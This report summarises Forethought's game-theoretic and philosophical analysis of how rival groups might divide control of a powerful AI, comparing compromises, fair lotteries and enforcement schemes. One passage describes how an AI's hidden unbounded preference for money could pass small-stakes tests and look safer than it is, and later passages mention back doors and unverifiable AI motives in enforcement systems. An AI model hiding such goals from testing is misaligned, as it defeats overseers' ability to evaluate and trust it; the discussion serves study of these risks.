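Today, people who think wellbeing consists of pleasure and people who think it consists of getting what you want both support curing diseases. With far more power, the first group might create uniformly blissful beings with almost no desires, while the second might create beings with complicated ambitions and the means to fulfil them. Forethought compares the two groups to two people who walk in different directions from the same place. They are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

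Suppose these two groups have equal claims and linear returns. They consider creating beings that are fairly blissful and get a fair amount of what they want.

| Arrangement | Value to the first group | Value to the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Draw for control, on average | 50 | 50 |
| Half of the resources each | 50 | 50 |
| All resources for a blend that works poorly | 5 | 5 |
| All resources for a blend that works very well | 90 | 90 |

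On demanding views, most blends will be like the one worth 5, because a compromise between two ideal beings may be close to worthless by both standards. The groups should then divide the resources or draw lots for them. Even a perfect blend could only double each group's result, from 50 to 100. Forethought points out that a hundredfold gain would require something close to ideal by a hundred different sets of values at once, and it does not expect such a thing to exist.

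This argument does not apply to groups that need few resources. Forethought recommends giving them what they want, since this could achieve a near-best future on many views with very few resources.

Bargaining invites threats, which do especially great harm according to some value systems. Suppose a group thinks that a given amount of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good. If other parties use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats against that group, the harm outweighs all the good from the remaining 99 per cent. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Parties who fear this have a further reason to prefer a lottery to bargaining.

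### A shared good that everyone values a little

Groups with linear returns have much more to gain from compromise if they share a goal. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something they all value, such as a flourishing civilisation. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies at 1 and a galaxy of the shared good at 0.001, with linear returns on both.

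If they act separately, everyone chooses copies and scores 1. If they all choose the shared good, there are a million galaxies of it, and each person scores 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. Everyone is a thousand times better off, even though each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times more than a galaxy of the shared good.

A fair lottery for all the galaxies produces no such gain. Each person has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The winner still values a galaxy of copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and so fills all million galaxies with copies.

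| Arrangement | Expected value to each person |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses their own galaxy for copies | 1 |
| Fair lottery for all the galaxies | 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 |
| Everyone funds the shared good | 1,000 |

Forethought uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, gives the example of nobles who care very little about the peasants but are far richer than them. A noble who gives money alone gets little in return, but a tax on all the nobles could help the peasants so much that every noble would prefer it. The economist Milton Friedman made a similar point in 1962, writing that people might be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did too.

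The gain from compromise depends on how many people take part. If N people each value the shared good m times as much as their private one, funding it together makes them better off only if N × m is greater than 1. With ten people and m at 0.001, each would score 0.01 instead of 1. The argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that serves millions of people with their own private aims than for one shared by two unified groups, each of which would have to value the shared good more than half as much as its own ideal.

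The lottery fails in this example because the winner wants unlimited copies. In its appendices, Forethought also considers people whose private wants are limited. Suppose nobody wants more than one galaxy of copies. The winner of a lottery would fill one galaxy with copies and use the other 999,999 for the shared good, so everyone would score about 1,000, almost as much as under the deal. If private wants are easy to satisfy, a single ruler may provide far more of the shared good than a million separate owners who can't coordinate.

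The winner might also fund the shared good because of evidential cooperation in large worlds. According to this idea, a vast number of distant people may think as the winner does. If the winner chooses the shared good, that is evidence that many of them will too, and the winner values what they create. Forethought notes that this could persuade even a dictator, but only one who accepts a disputed theory of decision-making and believes that such people exist.

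The argument also depends on people spending more on the shared good when it becomes cheaper for them. Forethought concedes that people rarely do this today. When donors learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought, they seldom give a larger fraction of their income. If people spend a fixed fraction on shared goods whatever the price, coordination will not raise that fraction.

People also will not always choose the good that the most people value. Suppose 1 billion of the world's 10 billion people belong to one nation. Each member values spending on the nation at 0.01 and spending on all humanity at 0.0001, compared with 1 for private goods. Each gets a return of 10 million (1 billion × 0.01) by coordinating with other members, but only 1 million (10 billion × 0.0001) by coordinating with everyone, so they would do better to fund the nation. A shared goal can also be harmful.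 Forethought gives the example of people who agree to punish wrongdoers excessively.

### Getting everyone to pay

If the other 999,999 people contribute to the shared good, the last person scores 1,000 by contributing too, but almost 1,001 by filling their own galaxy with copies. Everyone has the same reason not to contribute, which creates a free-rider problem.

One obvious remedy, a contract that takes effect only if enough people sign, has the same hold-out problem as conditional approval under MaxParC.

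Forethought modelled a contract in which people each pay $1 towards a shared good if at least 90 per cent sign. With 1,000 people who valued a dollar spent on the good at 1 per cent of a dollar for themselves, the contract had about a 33 per cent chance of taking effect. With 100 million people who valued it at 0.1 per cent, the chance was 99 per cent. When the same number valued it at 0.001 per cent, the chance fell to 0.001 per cent, even though a successful contract would have given everyone $900 of benefit for $1.

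Advanced technology could make it easier to free-ride on a public good. Some people who expect to be asked to share the cost may alter their own minds so that they no longer care about the good. Nobody will then ask them to pay, and if others fund the good, the free-riders will still have got what they wanted before the change. If everyone does this, nobody will fund it.

Forethought therefore thinks the best approach is a government that can tax people and spend the money on goods they vote for. This would make some people pay for things they don't value. Principals who choose a single AI's aims by binding vote have a similar power, because nobody has a separate galaxy to withhold. But if the agreement needs everyone's consent, each principal can refuse to join unless they get a private exemption.

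### How to measure the curve

The most direct way to find out whether a party has concave, linear or convex returns is to ask for the smallest guaranteed share it would accept in place of a 50% chance of getting everything. An answer below half suggests concave returns, and one above half suggests convex returns. But a party that expects to negotiate has a reason to exaggerate, so its choices when it has something to lose are better evidence than its answers.

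A participant may refuse a lottery because they have diminishing returns, because it seems unfair, or because they don't trust the person running it. To separate these motives, an experimenter could offer the same odds in a private gamble where nobody else can lose, and let the participant check the draw.

Large-scale evidence about people is thin. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* estimates that people spend about ten times as much on welfare, which spreads wealth, as on lottery tickets, which concentrate it. The essay guesses that returns are convex for the very poor, then concave, and finally linear for people who have satisfied their personal needs and turn to helping others. The behaviour of the very rich only partly supports the last step. Forethought estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth and that they give away about $50 billion, or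 6 per cent. They may still have private wants that diminish slowly, or they may not care much about other people's problems.

Researchers can test AIs as many times as they like, but the size of the prizes matters. The table shows how much an even chance of winning each prize is worth to AIs with the two coefficients that Forethought uses.

| Prize | Coefficient of 0.01 | Coefficient of 0.000001 |
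|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $69 | $500 |
| $100,000 | $69 | $48,750 |
| $10 million | $69 | $693,000 |

In a test with $1,000 prizes, the second AI would appear to have linear returns, even though it would give up a 50% chance of the universe for a few million dollars. Forethought suggests training AIs on prizes below $1,000 and then testing them on prizes of up to $100,000, to see whether they stay cautious with larger sums than those in training.

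Such a test could also make an AI look safer than it is. Suppose an AI has the first coefficient, but each dollar also gives it an extra trillionth of a unit of utility, with no upper limit. Over $100,000, this adds one ten-millionth of a unit, which no test of its choices is likely to detect. Over $1,000 trillion, it adds 1,000 units, while the rest of the AI's utility from money can never exceed 1 unit. A 50% chance of getting $1,000 trillion would therefore be worth about 500 units, far more than any modest payment.

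## Whether an equal chance is fair to those who lose

A party with linear returns is indifferent between half of the resources and a fair coin toss for all of them, but it may still think the toss is unfair to whoever loses. Others hold that an equal chance makes a winner-takes-all result fair. Economists and philosophers have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly in response to a theorem that rules out both views.

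### Diamond's coin

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi assumed that individuals and society should both rank gambles by expected utility. He also assumed ex ante Pareto, the principle that society should prefer one arrangement to another if everyone expects to do better under it. He proved that society must then rank arrangements by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. In *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (2022), Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber call this the key result in social choice theory, but think it has serious drawbacks.

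The economist Peter Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, compared giving a good to one person outright with tossing a coin for it. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, sets out the example with Ann, Bob and a prize worth 4 to whoever gets it.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Ann the prize | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 0 |
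| Toss a coin for it | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 4 | Ann 2, Bob 2 |

The total is 4 in every case, so a judge who adds up utilities with equal weights is indifferent between the two options. Diamond thinks the coin toss is better because it gives Bob a chance.

He argues against the assumption that society should rank gambles by expected utility. More precisely, he has to reject an axiom that Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, call State Dominance, which says that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good results in every state of the world. Tossing a coin for the prize and simply giving it to Ann have the same result if the coin lands heads, because Ann gets the prize either way. If it lands tails, the toss gives the prize to Bob instead, which an impartial judge thinks is equally good. State Dominance therefore implies that the coin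 toss is no better than giving Ann the prize. The axiom is closely related to independence, one of the foundations of expected utility theory. *Fairness, risk preferences and independence* shows that even very weak notions of ex ante fairness are inconsistent with independence.

Bradley and Stefánsson defend preferring the coin by suggesting that chances have diminishing value, much as resources do for many parties. If a 50% chance of the prize is worth more than half as much as certainty of it, then giving two parties a 50% chance each is worth more than giving one party the prize for certain.

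This defence has a drawback, which they illustrate with three people. A judge can give a good to the first person or toss a coin between the other two, in which case the winner gets slightly less of it. A judge who wants to spread the chances may prefer the toss, even though the outcome will be slightly worse however the coin lands.

Fleurbaey thinks such reasoning can go badly wrong. Suppose climate change will either help people near the poles and harm people near the equator, or do the reverse, with equal probability. Both regions are at 50 now, and one will end up at 90 and the other at 10. Everyone's expected result is still 50, so a judge who looks only at how equal expected results are would consider climate change harmless. Yet the same judge already knows they will consider the final distribution a disaster, whichever region loses.

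### Why not toss again?

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either of them directly. The coin lands in Abigail's favour, and Benjamin complains. The mother can now give Abigail the treat or toss again. If tossing was better than giving it to Abigail a minute ago, it seems it should be better now. But the same argument would apply after every toss, so neither child would ever get the treat.

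Bradley and Stefánsson reply that another toss would not treat the children equally. If the mother tosses again only because Abigail won, Benjamin's overall chance is three quarters, with a half from the first toss and a quarter from the second. Another answer is that the treat belongs to Abigail once the coin has landed, which Bradley and Stefánsson think is compatible with their reply. Trautmann and Wakker (2010) argue that the mother can be consistent by choosing resolutely, which means sticking to the plan she made before the toss.

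All these replies depend on the mother taking the past into account. Under standard decision theory, she should consider only what can still happen, so Benjamin's lost chance no longer matters. Defenders of the coin toss have to say that the lost chance does matter, either as part of the result or as a reason to keep to the plan.

The order of events also matters. If the mother sees the coin land before she decides which child gets heads, she is choosing the winner herself. Rivals who draw lots for control of an AI would likewise have to settle the list of principals and their odds before anyone could predict the result. A loser who then demanded a second draw would be asking for more than an equal chance.

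### Chances as a substitute for shares

Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asks when fairness requires a random choice, and argues that utilitarianism can't give an adequate answer. In his theory, fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, so two people with equal claims to a good should get equal amounts of it. If the good can't be divided, a lottery can give them equal chances instead. Equal chances are only a partial substitute for equal shares, because the winner's claim is fully satisfied and the loser's isn't satisfied at all.

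Broome's theory of fairness is about how people fare relative to each other, so it allows results that nobody wants. In passages quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, he writes that people with equal claims are treated with perfect fairness if they all get the same amount, even nothing. Two groups with equal claims on an AI would therefore have no complaint of unfairness against each other if somebody destroyed it.

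Fairness can't be the only consideration. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) discusses a rescuer who can save either five people or one. He thinks the fair procedure is to toss a coin, but that the rescuer should save the five without tossing it, because the greater good overrides fairness.

When claims differ in strength, the odds should differ too. A group with a claim three times as strong as its rival's would get a 75 per cent chance. Critics say such weights are almost impossible to calculate. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, defends weighted lotteries against their objections. Still, the weights would be especially hard to agree on for an AI. A group could base its claim on its size, its contribution to building the system, or how much it stands to lose, and each basis could give different odds.

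### Deciding as if you knew the result

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) rejects ex ante Pareto in some cases. It imagines two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind without treatment. A stranger, Teresa, can make only one of two medicines and must give it to both children. The first will leave both with considerably impaired sight (worth 0.8 to each). The second will completely preserve one child's sight (worth 1) and leave the other's severely impaired (worth 0.65). Each child is equally likely to keep full sight.

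The second medicine has an expected value of 0.825 for each child, so ex ante Pareto favours it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue for the first medicine as follows:

1. Suppose Teresa knew that Adam would be the lucky one. She would have to choose between 0.8 for each child, and 1 for Adam with 0.65 for Bill. They assume that she should choose 0.8 for each, because helping the worse-off child matters more than a slightly higher total.
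2. If she knew that Bill would be the lucky one, she should make the same choice for the same reason.
3. She therefore knows what she would choose with full information, whatever that information turned out to be.
4. It would be irrational to choose anything else now.

Each child's guardian would ask for the second medicine, but only because neither guardian knows which child will be lucky. If they knew, one would ask for the first medicine and the other for the second. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that agreement based on this ignorance can't justify the result to the child who loses.

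Their argument doesn't apply to every risk. If Adam were the only child, Teresa would choose the second medicine if she knew it would preserve his sight and the first if she knew it wouldn't. She can't predict which medicine she would choose with full information, so she has no reason to override the guardian's judgment.

### A draw worth 0.5 or a policy worth 0.45

Suppose the ecologists and the animal welfarists each value their own ideal at 1 and the other's at 0. They have found a policy worth 0.45 to each. The alternative is a fair draw for full control of the AI, which has an expected value of 0.5 for each. Both groups therefore prefer the draw, and ex ante Pareto favours it. But the draw is certain to leave one group with nothing.

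Suppose somebody has already held the draw and sealed the winner's name in an envelope. If the ecologists won, the draw gives them 1 and the welfarists 0, while the policy gives each group 0.45. If the welfarists won, the draw's numbers are reversed. A judge who would prefer the policy in both cases doesn't need to open the envelope. By Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument, this judge should choose the policy even though both groups want the draw.

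Fleurbaey proposes measuring how bad an unequal result is by finding the equal score for everybody that would be just as good. For example, a judge might take the square root of each score, average the roots and square the average. Scores of 1 and 0 are then as good as 0.25 for each group, far below the policy's 0.45.

The same judge would disagree with Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve about the medicines, because scores of 1 and 0.65 are as good by this measure as about 0.816 each, which is slightly better than 0.8. It is therefore easier to argue against a draw for control of an AI than against one for the medicines, because the losing group gets nothing, while Bill keeps some sight even if he loses.

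Fleurbaey objects to unequal results, not to risk itself. Suppose the groups could also try a risky project with an even chance of fully achieving both ideals, perhaps on different planets, and an even chance of achieving neither.

| Arrangement | Result if heads | Result if tails | Expected value for each group | Average value to the square-root judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw for control | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
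| Sure policy | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shared gamble | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The groups win or lose the shared gamble together, so the judge accepts their view that it is better than the policy. If the judge had instead added up the square roots of the scores, the policy would have scored higher, at about 1.34 against an average of 1 for the gamble. Fleurbaey considers that ranking unjustified because it overrides what everyone wants when there is no inequality to prevent.

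Utilitarians would choose the draw over the policy because the draw's total is 1 and the policy's is 0.9. But they would be just as happy to give the ecologists full control without a draw, so equal chances are not their reason for supporting it.

On Broome's theory, the policy is perfectly fair if the groups have equal claims, and the draw is only a substitute for fairness. The draw produces 0.1 more good in total, which may not be enough to override fairness and is a much weaker reason to do so than saving four more lives.

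Unlike the ex ante argument, the ex post argument needs a common scale. The judge has to assume that 0.45 means roughly the same for ecologists as for welfarists, and rival groups may never agree on that.

### Whether a lost chance still counts

The judge with the envelope may have overlooked that the welfarists, even if they lose a fair draw and get nothing, had an even chance of getting everything. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve discuss two views, taken from the philosopher David Wasserman, of why that chance might matter.

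One view is that equal chances are valuable only because they prevent favouritism. A developer choosing which group controls the AI might favour its friends, and a lottery would prevent this. But the sure policy also treats the two groups alike, so on this view the lottery has no advantage over it.

The other view is that a chance is itself something valuable that people can share fairly. The judge must then compare 0.45 for each group with a result in which one group has everything and the other has nothing, though both had an equal chance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a judge who holds this view could reasonably choose the draw. They don't say which view is right, but they point out that having had a chance does nothing for the loser's wellbeing and can only make the result less unfair.

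Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve mention an argument by the philosopher Michael Otsuka that objective chances may contribute more to fairness than merely subjective ones. Suppose two groups are racing to build the AI and outsiders think each has an even chance of winning. If one group already has a decisive lead that nobody knows about, the other has no objective chance, so by Otsuka's argument the race may be less fair than a coin toss.

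Both groups could also object that nobody asked for the judge's view. If Adam and Bill were adults and both wanted the second medicine, giving them the first might seem to disregard their autonomy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that people's autonomy covers only the choices they have a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa. But they accept that someone Adam and Bill had appointed to act for them might have good reason to do what they both wanted.

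Many decision-makers have both roles. In 2009, a US task force advised against routine mammograms for all women in their forties because the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits, though screening would have prevented some early deaths. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think doctors should not advise a patient to do something that is bad for her in expectation. But public officials also have a duty to the women who end up worst off, and could move money from other services to make screening less burdensome.

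If the ecologists and the welfarists hired an arbitrator to decide who controls their own AI, the arbitrator would be in the doctors' position and would have good reason to hold the draw that both groups prefer. A government deciding how the AI should treat everyone would be more like the task force.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the definition of ex ante Pareto is incomplete, partly because a group's prospects can depend on how we describe it. The welfarists have an even chance of winning, but "the group that will lose" has no chance, even if the welfarists are that group. The paper considers a strict reading, on which an arrangement is better for everyone only if it counts as better for everyone under every way of completing the definition. If descriptions such as "the group that will lose" are allowed, the draw fails this test, and the principle no longer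 favours it over the policy.

### One draw that nobody can repeat

The ex post objection is much weaker against many small draws, because luck evens out over them. If the groups held a hundred draws, each for a hundredth of the total value, each group would have only about a 14 per cent chance of doing worse than under the sure policy. In a single draw for everything, that chance is 50 per cent, and the loser gets nothing.

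Gerard Vong has criticised Broome's theory for assessing a lottery at a single moment, which he thinks can be unfair when the distribution takes place over a longer period. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (Le Blevennec, 2023) responds to this criticism. If a draw settles control of an AI permanently, no later round can make up for an unfair result, so all the fairness has to come from that one draw.

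People usually accept the result of a lottery more readily if they agreed to it first. In *Buy-in Before Randomization*, the blogger jefftk (2022) describes two children who both want to have their hair washed second. A coin toss seems fair until one loses and remembers having gone first last time, or having longer hair. He therefore won't toss the coin until both have agreed to accept the result.

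Most people affected by a powerful AI would never have such an opportunity. Suppose some villagers live near the wild land but have no place in the draw. The ecologists' ideal and the welfarists' ideal are each worth 0.1 to them, while the sure policy is worth 0.4. The draw now benefits the two groups at the villagers' expense, so ex ante Pareto no longer favours it. The two groups can agree to gamble with their own prospects, but that doesn't give them the right to gamble with the prospects of the villagers.

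People born later can't agree to the draw either. Benjamin had a chance of getting the treat until the coin landed, but a welfarist born a century after the ecologists won would have lost before she was born. Whether she had an equal chance depends on which moment counts. Before the draw, future welfarists had an even chance of living in the world they wanted, but she had no such chance at any time in her own life.

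The groups could instead hold a new draw each generation. Each generation would still have winners and losers, but neither set of values would be likely to lose every draw, and nobody would be bound by a draw held before they were born. As with time-sharing, this works only if no winner does anything irreversible.

### How much guarantees can do

A guaranteed minimum for the loser would reduce the inequality. Suppose the winner must give up enough to leave the groups with 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0. Each group still expects 0.5. By the square-root measure, the draw is now as good as giving each group 0.45, which is what the sure policy gives them. With any larger guarantee, the judge would prefer the draw. A stricter judge, who cared only about the worse-off group, would insist on a guarantee of at least 0.45, which would leave the winner with at most 0.55, little more than the loser.

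Guaranteeing the loser a minimum reduces the winner's benefit least when returns diminish quickly, but in that case the groups would do better to split the resources than to hold a draw. A draw with guarantees makes most sense when the groups can set aside that minimum but can't usefully divide the rest.

The guarantee would answer the objections about consent only if it covered the villagers and people born later as well as the losing group. Excluding monstrous options before the draw would protect all of them from the worst results. But it would not give them any say in how the AI is used, so someone who thinks people have a claim to a share in decisions will still consider the arrangement unfair.

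The choice between 0.5 and 0.45 also depends on how much inequality matters. The square-root judge raises each score to the power of 0.5 before averaging. A judge who used a power of 1 would not care about inequality. A judge who used any positive power below about 0.87 would prefer the policy to a draw without guarantees, so even a mild dislike of inequality is enough to favor the policy.

A judge who thinks a lost chance still counts could reach the opposite conclusion. Fleurbaey reports Broome's view that a person's utility can include the fairness of having had a chance. The square-root judge would prefer the draw only if having had an even chance were worth at least 0.12 to the losing group, or about an eighth of the value of full control. Experiments can show how many people would value a chance that highly, but not whether they are right to do so.

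## Whether the losers would honour the draw

Two groups can agree that a draw is fair and still fight over its result. When deciding whether to enter, each group compares its chance of full control with the other arrangements on offer. The group that loses no longer has that chance, and honouring the result would leave it with almost nothing, so it might get more by using force.

Suppose the ecologists and the welfarists have linear returns and value full control of the AI at 1. They toss a coin and the ecologists win. The welfarists think they would have a 40 per cent chance of seizing the AI, and each side would lose 0.1 in a fight. Fighting is therefore worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the welfarists, which is better than the 0 they get by honouring the draw. If the groups had instead split the AI's capacity equally, each would have a share worth 0.5, so a group facing the same odds would keep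 the peace.

If both groups expect this, the draw is worth less to them. The winner has a 60 per cent chance of keeping its prize and loses 0.1 defending it, so winning the draw is worth 0.5 instead of 1. Losing is worth 0.3. The draw is therefore worth 0.4 on average, and both groups would do better with a half share. Even the policy worth 0.45 to each, which looked worse than a fair draw worth 0.5, is now better for both. The risk of a fight favours compromise even though both groups have linear returns.

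A party with convex returns might break either arrangement. If it values half of the resources at only 0.25, it would prefer a fight worth 0.3 to a half share as well as to losing the draw.

### War as a costly lottery

Political scientists have studied this problem in wars between states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats war as a lottery that both sides pay to enter. In his example, two states can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each state, so both would prefer any split that gives each at least $31. Fearon asks why states ever fight when such deals exist.

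One possible explanation for war is that some prizes can't be divided. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains much, because states can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars among themselves by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Two princes could in principle have alternated on the Spanish throne, but this would have broken so many conventions that neither side could have made it work domestically.

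Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalises the argument. Suppose two states could fight a war over a territory. The first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, the second would have a 40 per cent chance, and the war would destroy a fifth of its value. As a share of the territory's original value, the war is worth 0.48 to the first state and 0.32 to the second. A lottery with the same odds destroys nothing, so it is worth 0.6 and 0.4. Both states should prefer the lottery even if they enjoy gambling, since it offers the same gamble without the damage.

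Powell concludes that the real obstacle is commitment. He compares the draw to arbitration between two parties to a contract. Both would rather pay an arbitrator than go to court if their chances of winning are about the same either way. But if the loser can go to court anyway, they gain little from arbitration.

Powell's draw gives each side the same chance of winning as the war it replaces. A draw based on each side's claims might not, and a group whose strength far exceeds its claims could refuse to take part, or take part and fight if it lost. *Parity Promotes Peace* reaches a similar result for a binding, fair coin toss. In theory, rivals of roughly equal strength agree to the toss, while a much stronger one prefers to fight. In the accompanying experiment, contrary to the theory, the toss reduced conflict even between unequal rivals.

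### When a compromise fails as well

A half share kept the peace in the first example because neither group could expect to win much by fighting. The odds could change, so the table shows what a party would do at different odds if fighting reduces its payoff by 0.1.

| Chance of winning a fight | Value of fighting | Party that lost the draw | Party with a half share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.05 | Honours the result | Keeps the deal |
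| 40% | 0.3 | Fights | Keeps the deal |
| 80% | 0.7 | Fights | Breaks the deal |

A compromise fails if one side later becomes able to take everything, and Forethought accepts that this is true of its proposed deal between the United States and China. States often keep agreements to protect their reputations and avoid sanctions, but neither matters much to a country about to gain a decisive advantage over all the others.

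The deal may collapse even before that happens. Suppose two countries are evenly matched today and a war would destroy a tenth of what they are fighting over. Each could expect to get 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 from a war. Next year, the first country's chance of winning will rise to 70 per cent. It could then expect to get 0.63 by fighting, so it will accept no less, and the second country will be left with 0.37. A patient second country would rather attack now. If the first country's chance rose only to 60 per cent, it would demand 0.54, and the second country would keep 0.46, slightly more than it could expect from attacking now.

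In Powell's model, peace between very patient rivals breaks down when the shift in the odds, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that survives a war, is larger than the fraction that a war destroys. If a war destroys a tenth of the prize, a shift of about 11 percentage points is enough. Fearon points out that the declining country fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

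Large advantages from striking first cause similar trouble. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If the side that strikes first has a 65 per cent chance of winning and loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, each side needs more than 0.55 of the prize to hold back, and no division can give both that much.

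Tomasik hopes repeated interaction will help, because a race to build AI has many intermediate steps at which rivals can reward cooperation and punish cheating. The gunslingers in Fearon's example can't rely on this, because whoever is killed can't retaliate. Repeated interaction may keep rivals honest during the early steps, when no single betrayal is decisive, but it may stop working just before one of them can win outright.

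A draw can be more stable than a compromise when control of the AI immediately makes the winner unbeatable. The loser then honours the result because it has no choice. But the winner no longer has any selfish reason to keep its promises, including any guarantees it gave the loser before the draw. The most dangerous case is when the winner's advantage grows slowly, so that the loser can still win a fight today but knows it won't be able to next year.

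### Giving the loser less reason to fight

The most direct remedy is to give the loser a consolation share. In the first example, a loser who expects 0.3 from a fight will accept anything above that, so the groups could agree on 0.69 for the winner and 0.31 for the loser. Each group would still expect 0.5 from the toss, and neither would have reason to fight after it.

This assumes that the winner can't take the share back. If control of most of the AI gave the winner a 95 per cent chance of winning a later fight, fighting would be worth 0.85 to it, more than the 0.69 it agreed to. The argument also assumes that the share doesn't make the loser much stronger. If the loser could use its 0.31 to raise its chance of winning from 40 to 50 per cent, fighting would be worth 0.4 to it, more than the share. Fearon describes the same difficulty with strategic territory. In 1939, Finland refused to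 give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

Many small draws also reduce the temptation to fight, because neither group is likely to end up with much less than half. But this works only if a few early wins do not help a group to seize the rest. A given group will win at least eight of the first ten draws about 5 per cent of the time, however many draws follow. If that lead is decisive, the later draws may never take place.

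The winner could instead take control gradually. Suppose a year's use of the AI is worth 1 and both groups value each year 10 per cent less than the one before, so all the years together are worth 10. The welfarists have lost the draw but would have an even chance of winning a fight, which would destroy a tenth of the value. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 to them.

If the ecologists take over at once and are certain to win any fight from next year on, they can offer the welfarists very little to prevent a fight now. They can let the welfarists use the AI for the whole first year, which is worth 1. After that, the ecologists could get 9 of the remaining 10 by force, so they can't credibly promise to give up more than 1, which is worth 0.9 today. The offer totals only 1.9, so the welfarists fight.

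If control passes slowly enough that the welfarists' chance of winning a fight falls by 10 percentage points in the first year, the ecologists could get only 5.4 by fighting next year. They can therefore credibly promise the welfarists up to 4.6, worth about 4.1 today. Adding the value of the first year's use brings the welfarists' total to as much as 5.1, which is more than they can expect from fighting. By the same calculation, a fall of 20 points would be too fast.

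A slow transfer therefore also compensates the welfarists, since they keep some of the AI's benefits for as long as they could fight for them. This works only if somebody can control the pace. An unexpected jump in the AI's abilities might move the odds by 50 percentage points in a month, whatever schedule the groups had agreed on.

The winner's control could also expire. Forethought suggests that an early deal might cover only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years or so, with new negotiations near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. A group that loses a draw for 20 years of control can wait for the next negotiations. But Forethought expects the side that is stronger when the period ends to dictate the new terms, and both sides may race to become stronger as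 the date approaches.

### Binding both sides in advance

Before the draw, neither group knows whether it will lose, so both may be willing to give up their power to resist. This is a reason to agree on the terms early. The groups would then do better to build the AI together and hold the draw only when the finished system can carry out the result. Drawing lots before the AI exists gives the loser years to build a rival system or sabotage the winner's, and no reason to help with the construction.

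*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries back a single laboratory. Forethought treats this as an example of merging, in which rivals combine functions until each depends on the other. The early members of the European Union did this with trade and competition policy, partly to make war between them less thinkable. A joint laboratory could build an AI that takes instructions from nobody before the draw and only from the winner afterwards. This arrangement assumes that neither side hides a back door in the system, keeps a copy, or has another AI that is nearly as good.

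Forethought also discusses using AI to enforce agreements between great powers in three other ways.

In the first, each country puts AI systems in charge of retaliation and programs them to respond to any breach, even when its leaders would no longer see any point in retaliating. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", designed to launch a nuclear counterattack even if its leaders were dead, was a crude version of this. An AI could match its response to the size of the breach.

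Forethought discusses a scheme in which each of two countries installs systems that would damage it if it broke the deal, and lets the other country inspect them. Two groups awaiting a draw could do the same, and revolt would then do the loser too much harm to be worthwhile. Forethought's main doubt is that an inspector may be unable to tell whether such a system would do what its owner claims.

In the third arrangement, the countries build a separate military force, run by AI and strong enough to punish whichever of them breaks the deal. Such a force would normally be too dangerous, because whoever captured it would control everything. Forethought thinks that AI controllers designed by both sides could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. The arrangement depends almost entirely on this assumption, and developers can't yet verify an advanced AI's motives as this requires. If the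 force had a hidden flaw, both countries would be at its mercy.

Forethought's other main proposal, balanced growth, needs no enforcer. The two powers grow in step, and each retaliates if the other pulls ahead. This works if each can see what the other has, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. Under the SALT and START nuclear treaties, satellites and inspections let each side check the other's weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable and neither could safely attack. Rivals with powerful AI might likewise each keep a way to disable the other's systems.

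Balanced growth suits a compromise much better than a draw for full control, because the winner of such a draw is supposed to pull ahead. A loser that can still disable the winner's AI can threaten to do so unless it gets a share, which turns the draw back into a negotiation.

Forethought worries that a country could develop the decisive technology in secret. Better monitoring would help with this. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney thinks that more shared knowledge of AI capabilities would probably make war less likely, but warns that a country might become more worried if it learned how much progress a rival had made. Such knowledge leads to war in Powell's model, where a country attacks because it can see the odds turning against it.

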